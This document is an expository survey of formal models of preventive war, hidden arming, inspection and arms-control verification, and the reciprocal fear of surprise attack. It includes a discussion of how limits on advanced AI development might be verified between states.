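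For example, suppose two states start with half the territory each, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its share. Suppose also that d is 0.9 and that a war reduces each side's total payoff by 1. The state making the demands then takes another 1% of the territory in every period, and its rival loses nearly everything over about fifty periods without ever having a reason to fight. If extra territory adds little to a state's military strength, however, the transfers usually stop at a rough balance of power.

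War becomes possible if a small transfer makes the odds of winning a war jump, as the loss of a mountain pass might. In 1939 Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. In Fearon's 1996 model, a jump of any size can cause war if the states are patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on treating the cost of war as a one-time loss, which becomes trivial compared with the value of a very long future. If war instead permanently destroys a fraction f of the prize, the jump must be at least f/(1 − f) to cause war, or 0.25 if war destroys a fifth. A capability threshold in AI could create such a jump if a little extra compute were enough to cross it.

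Disclosure is more useful when states bargain over the sources of power, because the declining state must be able to check that the rising state is keeping to any limit. The limit also has to be slow to undo. If the rising state could break it and gain its full strength within one period, the declining state would have no time to respond, even with perfect monitoring.

### Learning a rising state's aims

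In the worked example, both states know they want the same prize. Brandon Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure of its rival's aims. In the model, limited containment makes the rival's friendly behaviour more believable, so the declining state can learn more about those aims.

The declining state learns this from how its rival behaves under pressure, and could not learn it from an inventory of weapons. Containment also has a drawback, because even two states with compatible aims go through a period of limited competition while power is shifting.

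## Models of hidden arms investment as a cause of preventive war

Unlike a power shift that is certain to come, an arms programme may never start if the rising state expects its rival to detect it, but there is a danger that the rival will not.

In a 2014 article in *International Organization*, Debs and Monteiro modelled a target state that may be arming and a deterrer state that may attack to stop it. If the deterrer cannot be sure of detecting an investment in arms, the target may try to arm in secret, and the deterrer may attack without good evidence. Some of these attacks are mistaken preventive wars, meaning wars against a target that was not arming.

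### The order of moves

The basic version lasts two periods, and in each the two states divide a prize worth 1.

1. The target decides whether to invest in new arms, at a cost of k.
2. The deterrer receives a signal. If the target has invested, the deterrer gets unambiguous evidence of this with probability s, the detection probability. Otherwise the signal is ambiguous. A target that has not invested always produces the ambiguous signal, so the deterrer cannot tell it apart from one that has invested and escaped detection.
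3. The deterrer either attacks or offers the target a share of the prize. An attack destroys the investment.
4. In the second period, the new arms are ready if the target invested and the deterrer did not attack. The deterrer makes another offer, which has to match what the target could now get by fighting.

These models depend on a delay between investing in weapons and being able to use them. If the arms worked at once, the deterrer would have no chance to act before the target became stronger. The target hopes to get through the delay unnoticed and present its new strength as a fait accompli.

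Two quantities determine what the deterrer does when it knows that the target is arming. The effect of militarization, E, is the increase in the target's discounted payoff from war if its investment yields arms. The target can demand that much more in the second period, so E is also what the deterrer loses by letting the investment go ahead. The cost of preventive war, C, is what the two states together lose by fighting in the first period. The deterrer bears all of this loss because it makes the offers and, in peacetime, keeps everything saved by not fighting.

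If E is smaller than k, the target does not invest because the arms are not worth buying. If E is smaller than C, the deterrer will not attack even if it detects the investment, because it would lose more by fighting than by facing a stronger target later. There is peace in both cases, but in the second the target arms whenever E is larger than k.

### The detection threshold

In the interesting case, E is larger than both k and C, so the target would like the weapons and the deterrer would rather fight than let it have them.

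Suppose the deterrer attacks only if it gets clear evidence. A target that invests then pays k and gets E if it escapes detection, which happens with probability 1 − s. It will therefore stay unarmed if

(1 − s)E ≤ k,

which is the same as

s ≥ 1 − k/E.

If detection is at least this good, the target does not invest, the deterrer can safely ignore an ambiguous signal, and there is no war. Detection can be imperfect, but it must be very good if the weapons are cheap relative to their effect. For example, s must reach 75% if the investment costs a quarter of what it is worth, and 99% if it costs a hundredth.

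The cost of war does not appear in this condition. Once E is larger than C, the target knows that the deterrer will attack on clear evidence, and lowering the cost of war further does not add to the deterrence. Apart from the wasted investment, an attack leaves the target no worse off than peace, because the deterrer's peaceful offer was already as low as what the target could get by fighting.

This feature of the model exaggerates how hard deterrence is. Suppose that k is 0.1, E is 0.4 and C is 0.2, so that the threshold is 75%. If the states instead split evenly what peace saves, a target that provoked an attack would also lose its 0.1 share, and the threshold would fall to 60%.

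### Why both sides gamble

If detection falls short of the threshold, then in equilibrium the target invests only some of the time, and the deterrer attacks only some of the time when the signal is ambiguous. If the deterrer were sure the target had not invested, it would not attack after an ambiguous signal, so the target would do better by investing. If the deterrer were sure the target had invested, it would attack whatever the signal, so the target would do better by not investing.

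Each side's behaviour has to leave the other indifferent between its two options. After an ambiguous signal, suppose the deterrer puts the chance that the target has invested at b. Attacking costs it C and saves it bE on average, so it is indifferent if b equals C/E. The target's rate of investment has to produce exactly this level of suspicion. By Bayes' rule, it invests with probability

q = 1/[s + (1 − s)E/C].

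The target is indifferent if the expected gain from investing equals its cost. It gains E only if the deterrer neither detects the investment nor attacks on suspicion. Let r be the probability that the deterrer keeps the peace after an ambiguous signal. Then (1 − s)rE has to equal k, which gives

r = k/[(1 − s)E].

The table applies the article's formulas to the same illustrative numbers as before (E = 0.4, C = 0.2 and k = 0.1). These numbers do not come from the article and are not estimates for any real weapon.

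| Detection probability | Target invests | Peace after an ambiguous signal | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 71% | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Just below 0.75 | 80% | Almost 100% | 60% | Almost 0% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 100% | 0% | No wars |

An example with 300 disputes and a detection probability of 0.5 shows where these figures come from. The target invests in 200 of the disputes. The deterrer detects 100 of these investments and attacks each time. In the other 200 disputes the signal is ambiguous, and the target has invested in half of them. The deterrer attacks in 100 of these 200, which adds 50 justified attacks and 50 mistaken ones. A quarter of the 200 wars are therefore mistaken.

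Debs and Monteiro call these wars "mistaken" rather than "accidental" because the deterrer attacks deliberately. Given what it knows, attacking is as good as waiting. It would have chosen differently only if it had known that this target was unarmed.

### What partial transparency buys

Debs and Monteiro prove in general that better detection reduces both the chance of war and the share of wars that are mistaken. In the example, however, raising detection from zero to almost 75% lowers the chance of war only from 75% to 60%, and the last small improvement then reduces it to zero.

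Detection has so little effect on the chance of war because the target invests more often as detection improves. When the deterrer can detect most programmes, finding nothing is reassuring, so it becomes less willing to attack on suspicion. The target responds by investing more often, until a deterrer that finds nothing is as suspicious as before. In the example, a deterrer that sees no clear evidence thinks there is a 50% chance that the target has invested, whether it can detect none of the investments or 60% of them.

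Below the threshold, better detection does not reduce the average combined cost of war and arms, because the target's extra spending on arms equals the savings from fewer wars. With no detection, the expected cost of war is 0.15 (a 75% chance of losing 0.2) and the expected spending on arms is 0.05. Just below the threshold, these figures are 0.12 and 0.08. The total is 0.2 in both cases, and the formulas imply that it equals C at every level of detection below the threshold.

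In this model, neither state gains on average from partial transparency. The deterrer gains C only once detection reaches the threshold. The target gets the same payoff at every level of detection, so it has no reason to allow inspection even if inspection would prevent a war. As in the models of misjudged strength, this is partly because the deterrer keeps the entire gain from avoiding war.

The sudden drop at 75% also depends on the deterrer knowing exactly what the investment costs the target. Suppose the deterrer knows only that this cost, k, is between 0.05 and 0.15, with every value equally likely, while the target knows the true figure. The threshold then differs for each possible target, and the chance of war falls more gradually. It is about 57% when s is 0.6, 49% when s is 0.7, 38% when s is 0.75 and 24% when s is 0.8, and it reaches zero only at 0.875. Real governments are probably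 in a similar position. Improvements in detection would then reduce the chance of war most when detection is already fairly good, but the danger would not disappear suddenly at a single point.

### More effective attacks and more mistakes

In a longer version of the model, Debs and Monteiro find that a deterrer with a more effective attack makes more mistakes, although one might expect it to make fewer because it can wait for evidence. In this version, the game continues indefinitely and an attack takes away the target's ability to arm for N periods.

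Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and new arms would raise the target's share of the prize by about 0.11 in every later period. An attack costs 0.3, an investment costs 0.2, and the detection probability is 0.5. In any period when the target can arm, the results are as follows.

| Attack stops arming for | Target invests | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 26% | 65% | 68% |
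| 20 periods | 9% | 62% | 88% |

When the effects of an attack last longer (a larger N), the deterrer is willing to attack on weaker suspicion, so the target must invest less often to keep the deterrer from always attacking. Fewer investments mean fewer detections, and therefore slightly fewer wars. But the deterrer still attacks after 60% of ambiguous signals, because that is the rate that makes the target indifferent between investing and not investing, and it does not change with N. The target of such an attack is now much more likely not to have invested.

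A more effective attack makes war rarer only among situations where war is possible. It also makes war possible in situations where the deterrer would previously have thought it not worthwhile.

Lowering the cost of an attack has similar effects. In the two-period example with s at 0.5, reducing C from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the chance of war from 67% to 60% but raises the share of wars that are mistaken from 25% to 50%. Debs and Monteiro use this result to explain why powerful states may attack much weaker ones on ambiguous evidence, and they illustrate it with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

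### Attacks that fail and alarms that are false

The two-period model assumes that an attack always destroys the investment, and its result that perfect transparency brings peace depends on this assumption. If an attack works only 70% of the time, a target in the example that is certain to be attacked still expects to gain 0.12 from investing (a 30% chance of 0.4), more than the 0.1 it invests. The deterrer expects to save 0.28 by attacking, more than the 0.2 it loses by fighting. So the target invests even though the deterrer will see it, and the deterrer attacks every time.

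In general, the detection probability multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds must reach 1 − k/E. If attacks are too unreliable, no amount of transparency is enough. The example overstates the problem because it again assumes that the target loses only its investment when attacked. If the target also lost 0.1 from the war itself, perfect transparency would deter it again, even if attacks failed 30% of the time.

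The model also assumes that there are no false alarms. In practice, a target that is not arming may own equipment with civilian uses, or someone may forge a document about it, and the deterrer may take either as proof of arming. If false alarms are possible, peace without any arming is no longer an equilibrium, because a deterrer that was sure the target never armed would dismiss every alarm as false, and the target could then arm without fear of attack.

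Suppose that detection in the two-period example works 90% of the time, well above the threshold, but that 5% of innocent targets also trigger an alarm. The target then has to arm about 5% of the time for the deterrer to be willing to act on alarms, and the deterrer attacks after about 83% of them. The chance of war is about 8%, and half of the wars are mistaken. This chance is still much lower than the 60% or more below the threshold, so a low rate of false alarms weakens the result without overturning it. Some mistaken wars would remain even with excellent intelligence.

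The deterrer must also know how much the arms it detects would shift power. Suppose it sees an investment but thinks E is equally likely to be 0.3 or zero. It expects to lose 0.15 by waiting and 0.2 by attacking, so it waits. A target that knows E is 0.3 can then arm openly. Uncertainty about the size of a power shift made war less likely in *Peaceful Uncertainty* too, but here it also removes the threat of attack that would have stopped the target from arming.

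### Buying off the target

The deterrer in the two-period model can stop an investment only by attacking. In a guest post on the international relations blog The Duck of Minerva, the political scientist William Spaniel objected that any account of preventive war should also consider bargaining over the weapons programme itself. The deterrer could offer the target a little less than the target could demand once it had the weapons. Because the target would save the cost of building them, it would have no reason to break the agreement, even if the deterrer could not see what it was doing.

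Such a deal fails if the necessary payment is so large that the deterrer would rather fight. If weapons are cheap, the target needs a large payment to give them up, and the states may face the risk of war described above. If weapons cost more, a smaller payment is enough and both states can be better off. Spaniel concludes that a target may gain when arming becomes more expensive, up to a point. If arming becomes too expensive, the target's threat to arm is no longer believable and the deterrer has no need to pay.

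He argues that weapons inspections work largely in this way. Inspectors put the cheapest and most likely places to build weapons out of use, even if they cannot be sure of finding everything. In the two-period example, doubling k from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the detection threshold from 75% to 50%. With detection held at 50%, this change would reduce the chance of war from 67% to zero.

In their reply, Debs and Monteiro agreed that bargaining over weapons programmes deserved more study and that inspections might affect the cost of building. But they put more weight on information, because in their model inspections that reveal enough prevent both war and arming. They also pointed out that a deterrer may attack even if it knows the target is not arming now, because it doubts it would detect a later attempt. A single honest inspection would not remove this fear, since the deterrer needs to expect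 good detection for as long as the target could start a programme.

The longer version of their model includes concessions. The deterrer can offer the target more than it could get by fighting, as long as there is no sign of arming, so the target has something to lose if it is caught. With the numbers used for the table on effective attacks, the target would need an extra 0.032 of the prize in each period to stay unarmed. The deterrer would concede up to 0.058 if an attack stopped arming for five periods, but only 0.030 if it stopped arming for twenty. A concession can therefore keep the peace when the deterrer has the weaker attack, but a deterrer with the stronger one would rather risk war.

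Better detection reduces the concessions needed to keep the peace, because the target is less likely to get away with taking the payments and building weapons as well. In this example, the detection probability has to reach 80% to keep the peace without concessions, but with them it has to reach only about 51% if an attack lasts twenty periods and 27% if it lasts five. The pessimistic result about partial transparency therefore applies mainly to rivals that cannot make such deals. When they can, a moderate improvement in detection may make a deal possible.

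Debs and Monteiro show that even very patient states can fail to reach a deal, because a patient target cares more about the future benefits of being armed and demands larger concessions to give them up.

A remedy that makes war less likely can also encourage arming. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) describes war as the "punishment" for entering a dispute. An institution that makes disputes less likely to end in war reduces this punishment, so states may arm more, which could offset the institution's benefits. In the model of hidden investment, a mediator who prevented half of the attacks that followed detection would have the same effect on the target as halving the detection probability, for example from 80% to 40%.

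### When both sides can arm

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the target hides its investment because the deterrer would destroy it. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, find that states have reasons to keep each other uncertain about their military capacity even without this threat. In their models, two states that start with no private information both invest in military capacity and then bargain. If bargaining fails, they fight, and the outcome depends on what each has built. The states create the uncertainty themselves, even though it brings a risk of war.

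A simplified case with only one state arming shows how this can happen. Suppose the state can spend 0.05 on arms that raise its payoff from war from 0.3 to 0.5. Its rival cannot see whether it has armed and makes a single offer. If the rival were sure the state had armed, it would offer 0.5, and the state could get the same offer without arming and save the 0.05. If the rival were sure the state had not armed, it would offer 0.3, and the state could arm, refuse the offer and fight, for a net payoff of 0.45.

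So in equilibrium the state arms only some of the time. If war costs each side 0.1, the state arms half the time, and the rival makes the low offer a quarter of the time. War follows when an armed state receives the low offer, which happens one time in eight.

The arms are already usable when the bargaining starts, and the armed state is the one that chooses to fight, so this war is not preventive. If the rival could see the arms, it would always offer an armed state 0.5, and there would be no war. But the state would then arm every time, since 0.45 is better than the 0.3 it would get unarmed. In Debs and Monteiro's model, by contrast, perfect transparency prevents both the arming and the war, because the deterrer has time to attack before the weapons are ready. If rivals can see weapons only once they are finished, transparency may prevent war without slowing the arms race.

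The example also suggests why states that are not planning an attack spend so much on military secrecy, one of the facts Meirowitz and Sartori set out to explain. But their models do not include a deterrer that can strike during a period of weakness. If both states could arm in secret and attack before the other was ready, each would be both target and deterrer. Neither model covers this case, which may better describe two great powers.

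States can also create private information without building anything. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can pay to learn its own strength, for example through secret exercises, weapons tests or proxy conflicts, before it responds to an offer. If learning is very expensive, the state does not do it, so neither side knows anything the other does not, and there is peace. If learning is cheap, the state always does it, and fights if it turns out to be stronger than the other side assumed when making the offer.

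The risk of war is highest when learning has a moderate cost, because the rival then cannot tell whether the state knows its own strength. If uncertainty is high and war is not very costly, the rival may make a low offer suited to a state that knows its own strength. A state that has learned it is weak accepts this offer, but one that has learned nothing refuses it and fights. In that case, the war would have been prevented if the state had known its own strength, even if the rival had not. In this model, a ban that made secret weapons tests somewhat more expensive could therefore increase the risk of war, while a ban that made them too expensive to be worthwhile would remove it.

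## Models of watching a weapons programme and agreeing to inspections

The model of hidden investment treats arming as a single decision that takes effect one period later. A real weapons programme can take many years, and a rival that sees only parts of it can keep watching before it decides whether to attack. *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, models how the spread of new weapons leads to war. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe ask how long the rival should wait.

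### Attacking when success seems near

In their model, a nuclear programme has an early stage, such as building a reactor to produce fissile material, and a late stage that ends with a usable weapon. In each period, the target works on the programme and may complete its current stage. The deterrer sometimes learns which stage the programme is in, and otherwise learns nothing. It attacks if it knows the programme is in the late stage, and waits if it knows the programme is in the early one.

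Suppose each period is a year and the target has a 20% chance per year of completing either stage. The deterrer has just learned that the programme is in the early stage. If n years then pass without news or a finished weapon, it should put the chance that the programme has reached the late stage at

0.2n/(1 + 0.2n).

The deterrer's estimate is 17% after one year, 29% after two and 38% after three. If it then gets proof that the programme is still in the early stage, the estimate falls back to zero.

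The estimated probability that the programme is in the late stage does not always keep rising towards certainty. If the target had a 40% chance per year of completing that stage, the estimate would never exceed 37.5%, because a programme that had been in it for long would probably have produced a weapon already.

The deterrer can put off the costs of war by waiting, and may learn that the programme is still far from success. But the target may finish the weapon first, and then an attack would come too late. The deterrer attacks without proof once this risk outweighs the benefit of waiting. It attacks sooner if the weapon would shift power more or if war would cost less.

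The following table applies the model to a deterrer that attacks after three years in a row without news. The figures are illustrative.

| Chance per year of learning the stage | Target gets the weapon | War against a late-stage programme | Mistaken war (programme still early) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| 25% | 22% | 43% | 36% |
| 50% | 24% | 59% | 17% |
| 75% | 24% | 73% | 3% |
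| 100% | 20% | 80% | 0% |

"Mistaken" means something slightly different here than in the model of hidden investment. The target really is building a weapon, but the deterrer attacks earlier than it would have if it had known how little progress the target had made.

Better intelligence reassures the deterrer when it reveals an early-stage programme. In the example, perfect intelligence eliminates mistaken wars and extends the average time before a war or a finished weapon from just under three years to five. But it also triggers an attack whenever it reveals a late-stage programme. These effects nearly cancel out: as intelligence improves, the total chance of war falls from 82% to about 76%, then rises to 80%. The target is most likely to get the weapon when intelligence is moderately good, because a reassured deterrer gives it more time to work.

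If the deterrer attacked only when it had proof, there would be no mistaken wars for better monitoring to prevent. Raising the chance that the deterrer learns the programme's stage from 25% to 100% would then raise the chance of war from 50% to 80% and lower the chance that the target gets the weapon from 50% to 20%. Bas and Coe find that better monitoring usually makes war more likely and the target less likely to get the weapon, except when monitoring is poor and the deterrer is quick to attack on suspicion.

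They also find that making a weapon easier to build may make a target less likely to get it. Suppose that in the 50% row of the table, the target's chance of completing the late stage rises from 20% to 30% per year, and the deterrer responds by attacking after one year without news instead of three. The target's chance of getting the weapon then falls from 24% to 10%. Sabotage or export controls that slow a programme could make the target more likely to get the weapon if they lead the deterrer to wait too long.

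The evidence for the model is mixed. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe found preventive attacks in about 6% of cases where intelligence estimates put the programme less than four years from success, and in 1.9% of cases where success seemed further off. States were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the first group. But attacks are rare, and Bas and Coe mostly had to use American estimates even when another country was the likely attacker.

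Some of the best-known strikes also fit the theory badly. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and Bas and Coe classify both programmes as early-stage because neither country had finished its reactor. One possible reason is that bombing a reactor after it starts operating can spread radioactive material. The model assumes the cost of an attack stays constant as the programme advances. If the cost rises, the deterrer has a reason to attack early even when it knows the programme is far from success.

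### When the two sides can make a deal

In the models discussed so far, the deterrer cannot offer the target concessions in return for stopping its programme. *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (Bas and Coe, 2018) allows such deals and finds that they are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal has to be more generous, but the deterrer can enforce it by threatening immediate war, whereas it can enforce an early deal only with sanctions. A target that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and keep working.

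A chapter published by the Carnegie Endowment (2018) places the best moment for bargaining in a different period, a "Goldilocks zone" that begins when a state first becomes able to produce fissile material. The state then has something to trade but can still promise restraint fairly convincingly. As the programme matures, that promise becomes harder to believe. In the other account, being close to a weapon helps bargaining because it makes the deterrer's threat credible.

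In either case, the deterrer needs to be able to check that the target has stopped. Inspectors could in principle watch every relevant site all the time, at a small fraction of the cost of a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the difficulty of seeing what a rival is doing cannot by itself explain why states so rarely agree to limit arms. They attribute this to the transparency-security trade-off, which arises because the same inspections can help the other side fight.

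### A lower and an upper limit on openness

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the deterrer offers the target a larger share of the prize for as long as it stays unarmed. Inspections must reveal enough to deter the target from cheating, but not so much that the deterrer would rather use the information to attack.

The earlier example of a visible power shift of 0.5 can show both limits. War now is worth 6 to the deterrer and 2 to the target, out of a possible 10, so a deal that avoids war saves 2. Once armed, the target could get 7 by fighting. The discount factor is still 0.9. Suppose each period of secret work reduces the target's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20% chance of producing the weapon. Without a deal, the deterrer attacks at once.

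If inspections give the deterrer no military advantage, a target that cheats for one period has a 20% chance of gaining 5. After discounting and subtracting the cost of the work, this is worth 0.8. The deterrer can offer at most the 2 that the deal saves. The target loses this reward if it completes the weapon, which ends the deal, or if it fails and inspectors catch it. Let s be the chance that they detect its work in a given period. Cheating does not pay if

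0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8s) × 2 ≥ 0.8,

which requires s to be at least 31%. More generally, let m be the chance that a period's work succeeds, k its cost, U what the deal saves, d the discount factor, and G the target's gain from being armed instead of being caught and punished. The condition is

d[m + s(1 − m)]U ≥ dmG − k.

The lower limit rises if the weapon is quicker to build or more powerful. Coe and Vaynman point out that cheating on a total ban would change the balance of power more than cheating on a limit of a hundred weapons, so a state with nuclear expertise would need closer monitoring under the ban.

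The upper limit exists because the target can expel the inspectors and openly try to build the weapon before the deterrer reacts. With these numbers, the target stays in the deal only if it gets at least 2.89, which leaves the deterrer at most 7.11. The deterrer will attack if what it learns from inspections raises its chance of winning from 70% to more than 81%, because that raises the value of attacking from 6 to more than 7.11.

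If the deterrer's own intelligence detects cheating 10% of the time and inspections can raise that rate, the two limits depend on how much the same inspections would help the deterrer in a war.

| Rise in deterrer's chance of winning for each extra 10 points of detection | Lower limit on detection | Upper limit on detection | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | None | Yes |
| 2 points | 37% | 66% | Yes |
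| 4 points | 51% | 38% | No |

In the last row, inspections good enough to deter cheating are too revealing to be safe, so no level of openness works. The lower limit rises down the table because a deterrer with a better chance of winning demands more, which leaves less to reward the target.

Coe and Vaynman find that if there is no trade-off, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. This changes the conclusion one would draw from Debs and Monteiro's model, in which uncertainty about arming leads to war. The target would remove that uncertainty by opening up if it could trust the deterrer not to exploit what it saw, so the uncertainty persists because of a commitment problem on the deterrer's side.

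Refusing inspections is also weaker evidence of arming than it appears. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal the target state stays closed even when everyone knows it is arming, because openness would only weaken it in a war. A state that is not arming can have the same reason to stay closed.

### Iraq, the interwar treaties and the Cold War

Iraq after the Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials mostly took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

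Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. This conclusion may be too strong, since they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. To prevent war, inspections would have had to continue indefinitely, and Washington would have had to accept a regime it wanted to remove.

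Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so monitoring a limit on air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused them, partly because its stocks of war material were so low that it did not want even France to find out. France relied on a British promise of help against Germany, and might have stopped believing it if it had known.

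During the Cold War, satellites let each side verify limits on missiles in fixed silos without inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was harder to verify because it banned missiles on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

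These cases support the theory, but it is hard to measure how severe a trade-off is independently of whether the two sides reached a deal. For example, Soviet leaders decided in the 1980s that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it, perhaps partly because they already wanted a treaty.

The treaty shows that better inspection methods can widen the range of openness that states will accept. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to be competent and impartial, and Iraq's experience with infiltrated inspection teams suggests this could be difficult.

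### Technologies with civilian and military uses

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend the argument to dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. As Katzke and Futerman explain in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), the prospects for arms control depend on how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy.

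These properties correspond roughly to the two limits on openness. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to catch cheating, which makes the lower limit harder to reach. If the technology is widely integrated, inspectors will see many unrelated secrets, which lowers the upper limit. A deal is therefore most likely when military and civilian uses are easy to distinguish and the technology is not widely integrated, and least likely when both conditions are reversed.

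Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the unfavourable category. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, they describe AI as being in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian applications are often functionally identical, and inspectors would need intrusive access to military and economic secrets to check them. Nuclear technology, by contrast, has visible infrastructure and a narrow range of uses.

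They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI systems easier to distinguish from civilian ones. Its members would enforce common standards, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant systems, or for fear of losing access to valuable markets.

The cartel would mainly address the lower limit, since inspectors could learn more from a less intrusive check. But a government planning to cheat could leave the watermark off a military system, so inspectors would still need a way to find unmarked systems. Labels would also do little to reassure a rival that fears a general-purpose civilian system, since a government could later turn the same system to military use.

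### Keeping AI training apart from military computing

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but argue that a ban on developing artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be much easier to verify. With current methods, such a project would need the very largest data centers, which rivals could identify by their size and specialised chips. Superintelligence is also not integrated into the economy, because it does not exist yet.

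States could also reduce what inspections expose by keeping the clusters of chips that train the most advanced AI systems separate from those that run military AI. Inspectors could then examine a training cluster without seeing military operations. This would raise the upper of the two limits, much as the missile sensor did.

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips. Separation also does not protect commercial secrets, because an inspector who learned how a company trained its models could help a rival catch up, even without seeing any military work.

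They also argue that verification need not be very reliable, because racing is so dangerous that each state would prefer restraint if it expected the other to hold back. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. But this result depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the required confidence would rise to 50%, and if it were more than 10, a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would not.

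Separating the clusters may also make them better targets. Katzke and Futerman point out that satellites can already see very large data centers, so declaring their locations would reveal little. But inspectors would confirm which ones train the most advanced systems. A rival could then attack those sites without hitting the computers that run the other state's armed forces, which might make a limited strike seem less likely to start a wider war.

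## Models of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A state that knows its most valuable sites are exposed may strike first for fear of losing them, even if it does not want a war. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this fear in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), and in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

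An attack driven by reciprocal fear is pre-emptive rather than preventive, and it can happen without a long-term shift in power. The two states may be equally strong and expect to remain so for decades. Both would be best off with lasting peace, and one attacks only because it doubts that the other will keep the peace. Later sections cover experiments on fear-driven attack and how often wars have begun this way.

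### When fear justifies a first strike

Suppose two states decide at the same moment whether to strike or wait. The table shows how much a state loses under each combination of choices, compared with peace. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 0 | 10 |
| State strikes | 2 | 6 |

If the state is sure that its rival will wait, it waits too. If it thinks its rival will strike with probability p, its expected loss is 10p if it waits and 2(1 − p) + 6p if it strikes. Striking gives the smaller expected loss when p is above one third.

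More generally, let a be the cost of striking a rival that waits, b the cost of waiting while the rival strikes, and c the cost when both strike. A state strikes if

p > a/(a + b − c).

This limit depends on the losses from two possible mistakes. Attacking a rival that would have waited lowers a state's payoff by a, while waiting for a rival that attacks lowers it by b − c compared with striking. Schelling gives an equivalent condition. In the example, these losses are 2 and 4, so a state may strike even if it thinks its rival will probably wait.

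If each state learns exactly where the other keeps its forces, a first strike becomes more effective. The loss from striking first then falls from 2 to 1, and the loss from waiting while the rival strikes rises from 10 to 14. If the loss when both strike stays at 6, the limit falls from 33% to 11%.

If only one state reveals its locations, the limit falls to 20% for both states. The rival is more willing to strike because it would now lose less by striking, and the state that revealed its locations is more willing because it has more to lose by waiting.

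The initial fear can come from a rival's motive for preventive war. Suppose a rising state thinks there is a 15% chance that its rival will attack to stop its rise. It will wait if it tolerates a risk of up to 33%, but strike first if known locations have lowered that limit to 11%.

The formula applies only if waiting while the rival strikes is worse than striking at the same time. Otherwise, a state that expects an attack has no reason to strike too. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that one side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict causes small losses and moving first brings a large advantage. Under other conditions, a state that expects aggression becomes more cautious.

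### Known risks and false alarms

Schelling finds that when two states are rational and both know the risks, their fears of surprise attack do not build on each other to the point where even a tiny risk leads to war.

Suppose each state has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake or through irrationality, and both know this. Since 20% is below the limit of 33%, neither has a reason to attack deliberately. Each can work out that this is also true of the other, so fear of a surprise attack doesn't raise the risk above 20%. But if one state's risk were 40%, its rival would strike in self-defence. The first state would expect this and strike too, making war certain.

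Small risks can add up. If the states take turns and each has a 4% chance of attacking by mistake on each of its turns, a given state has about a 34% chance of doing so within ten of its turns. In the example, this risk is enough for whichever state moves first to attack immediately.

Schelling does find a way for each state's fear to increase the other's, through imperfect warning systems. A state can make its system more sensitive so that it misses fewer real attacks, but the system will then give more false alarms, such as when it mistakes seagulls for bombers. A more frightened state accepts more false alarms, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. This frightens its rival, and the rival then makes its own system more sensitive.

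Suppose each state's chance of a mistaken attack is 2% plus a fraction r of its rival's chance. Both chances settle at 2%/(1 − r), which is 4% if r is 0.5 and 20% if r is 0.9. The 20% figure is below the limit of 33%, but well above the limit of 11% that applies when both sides know where to strike.

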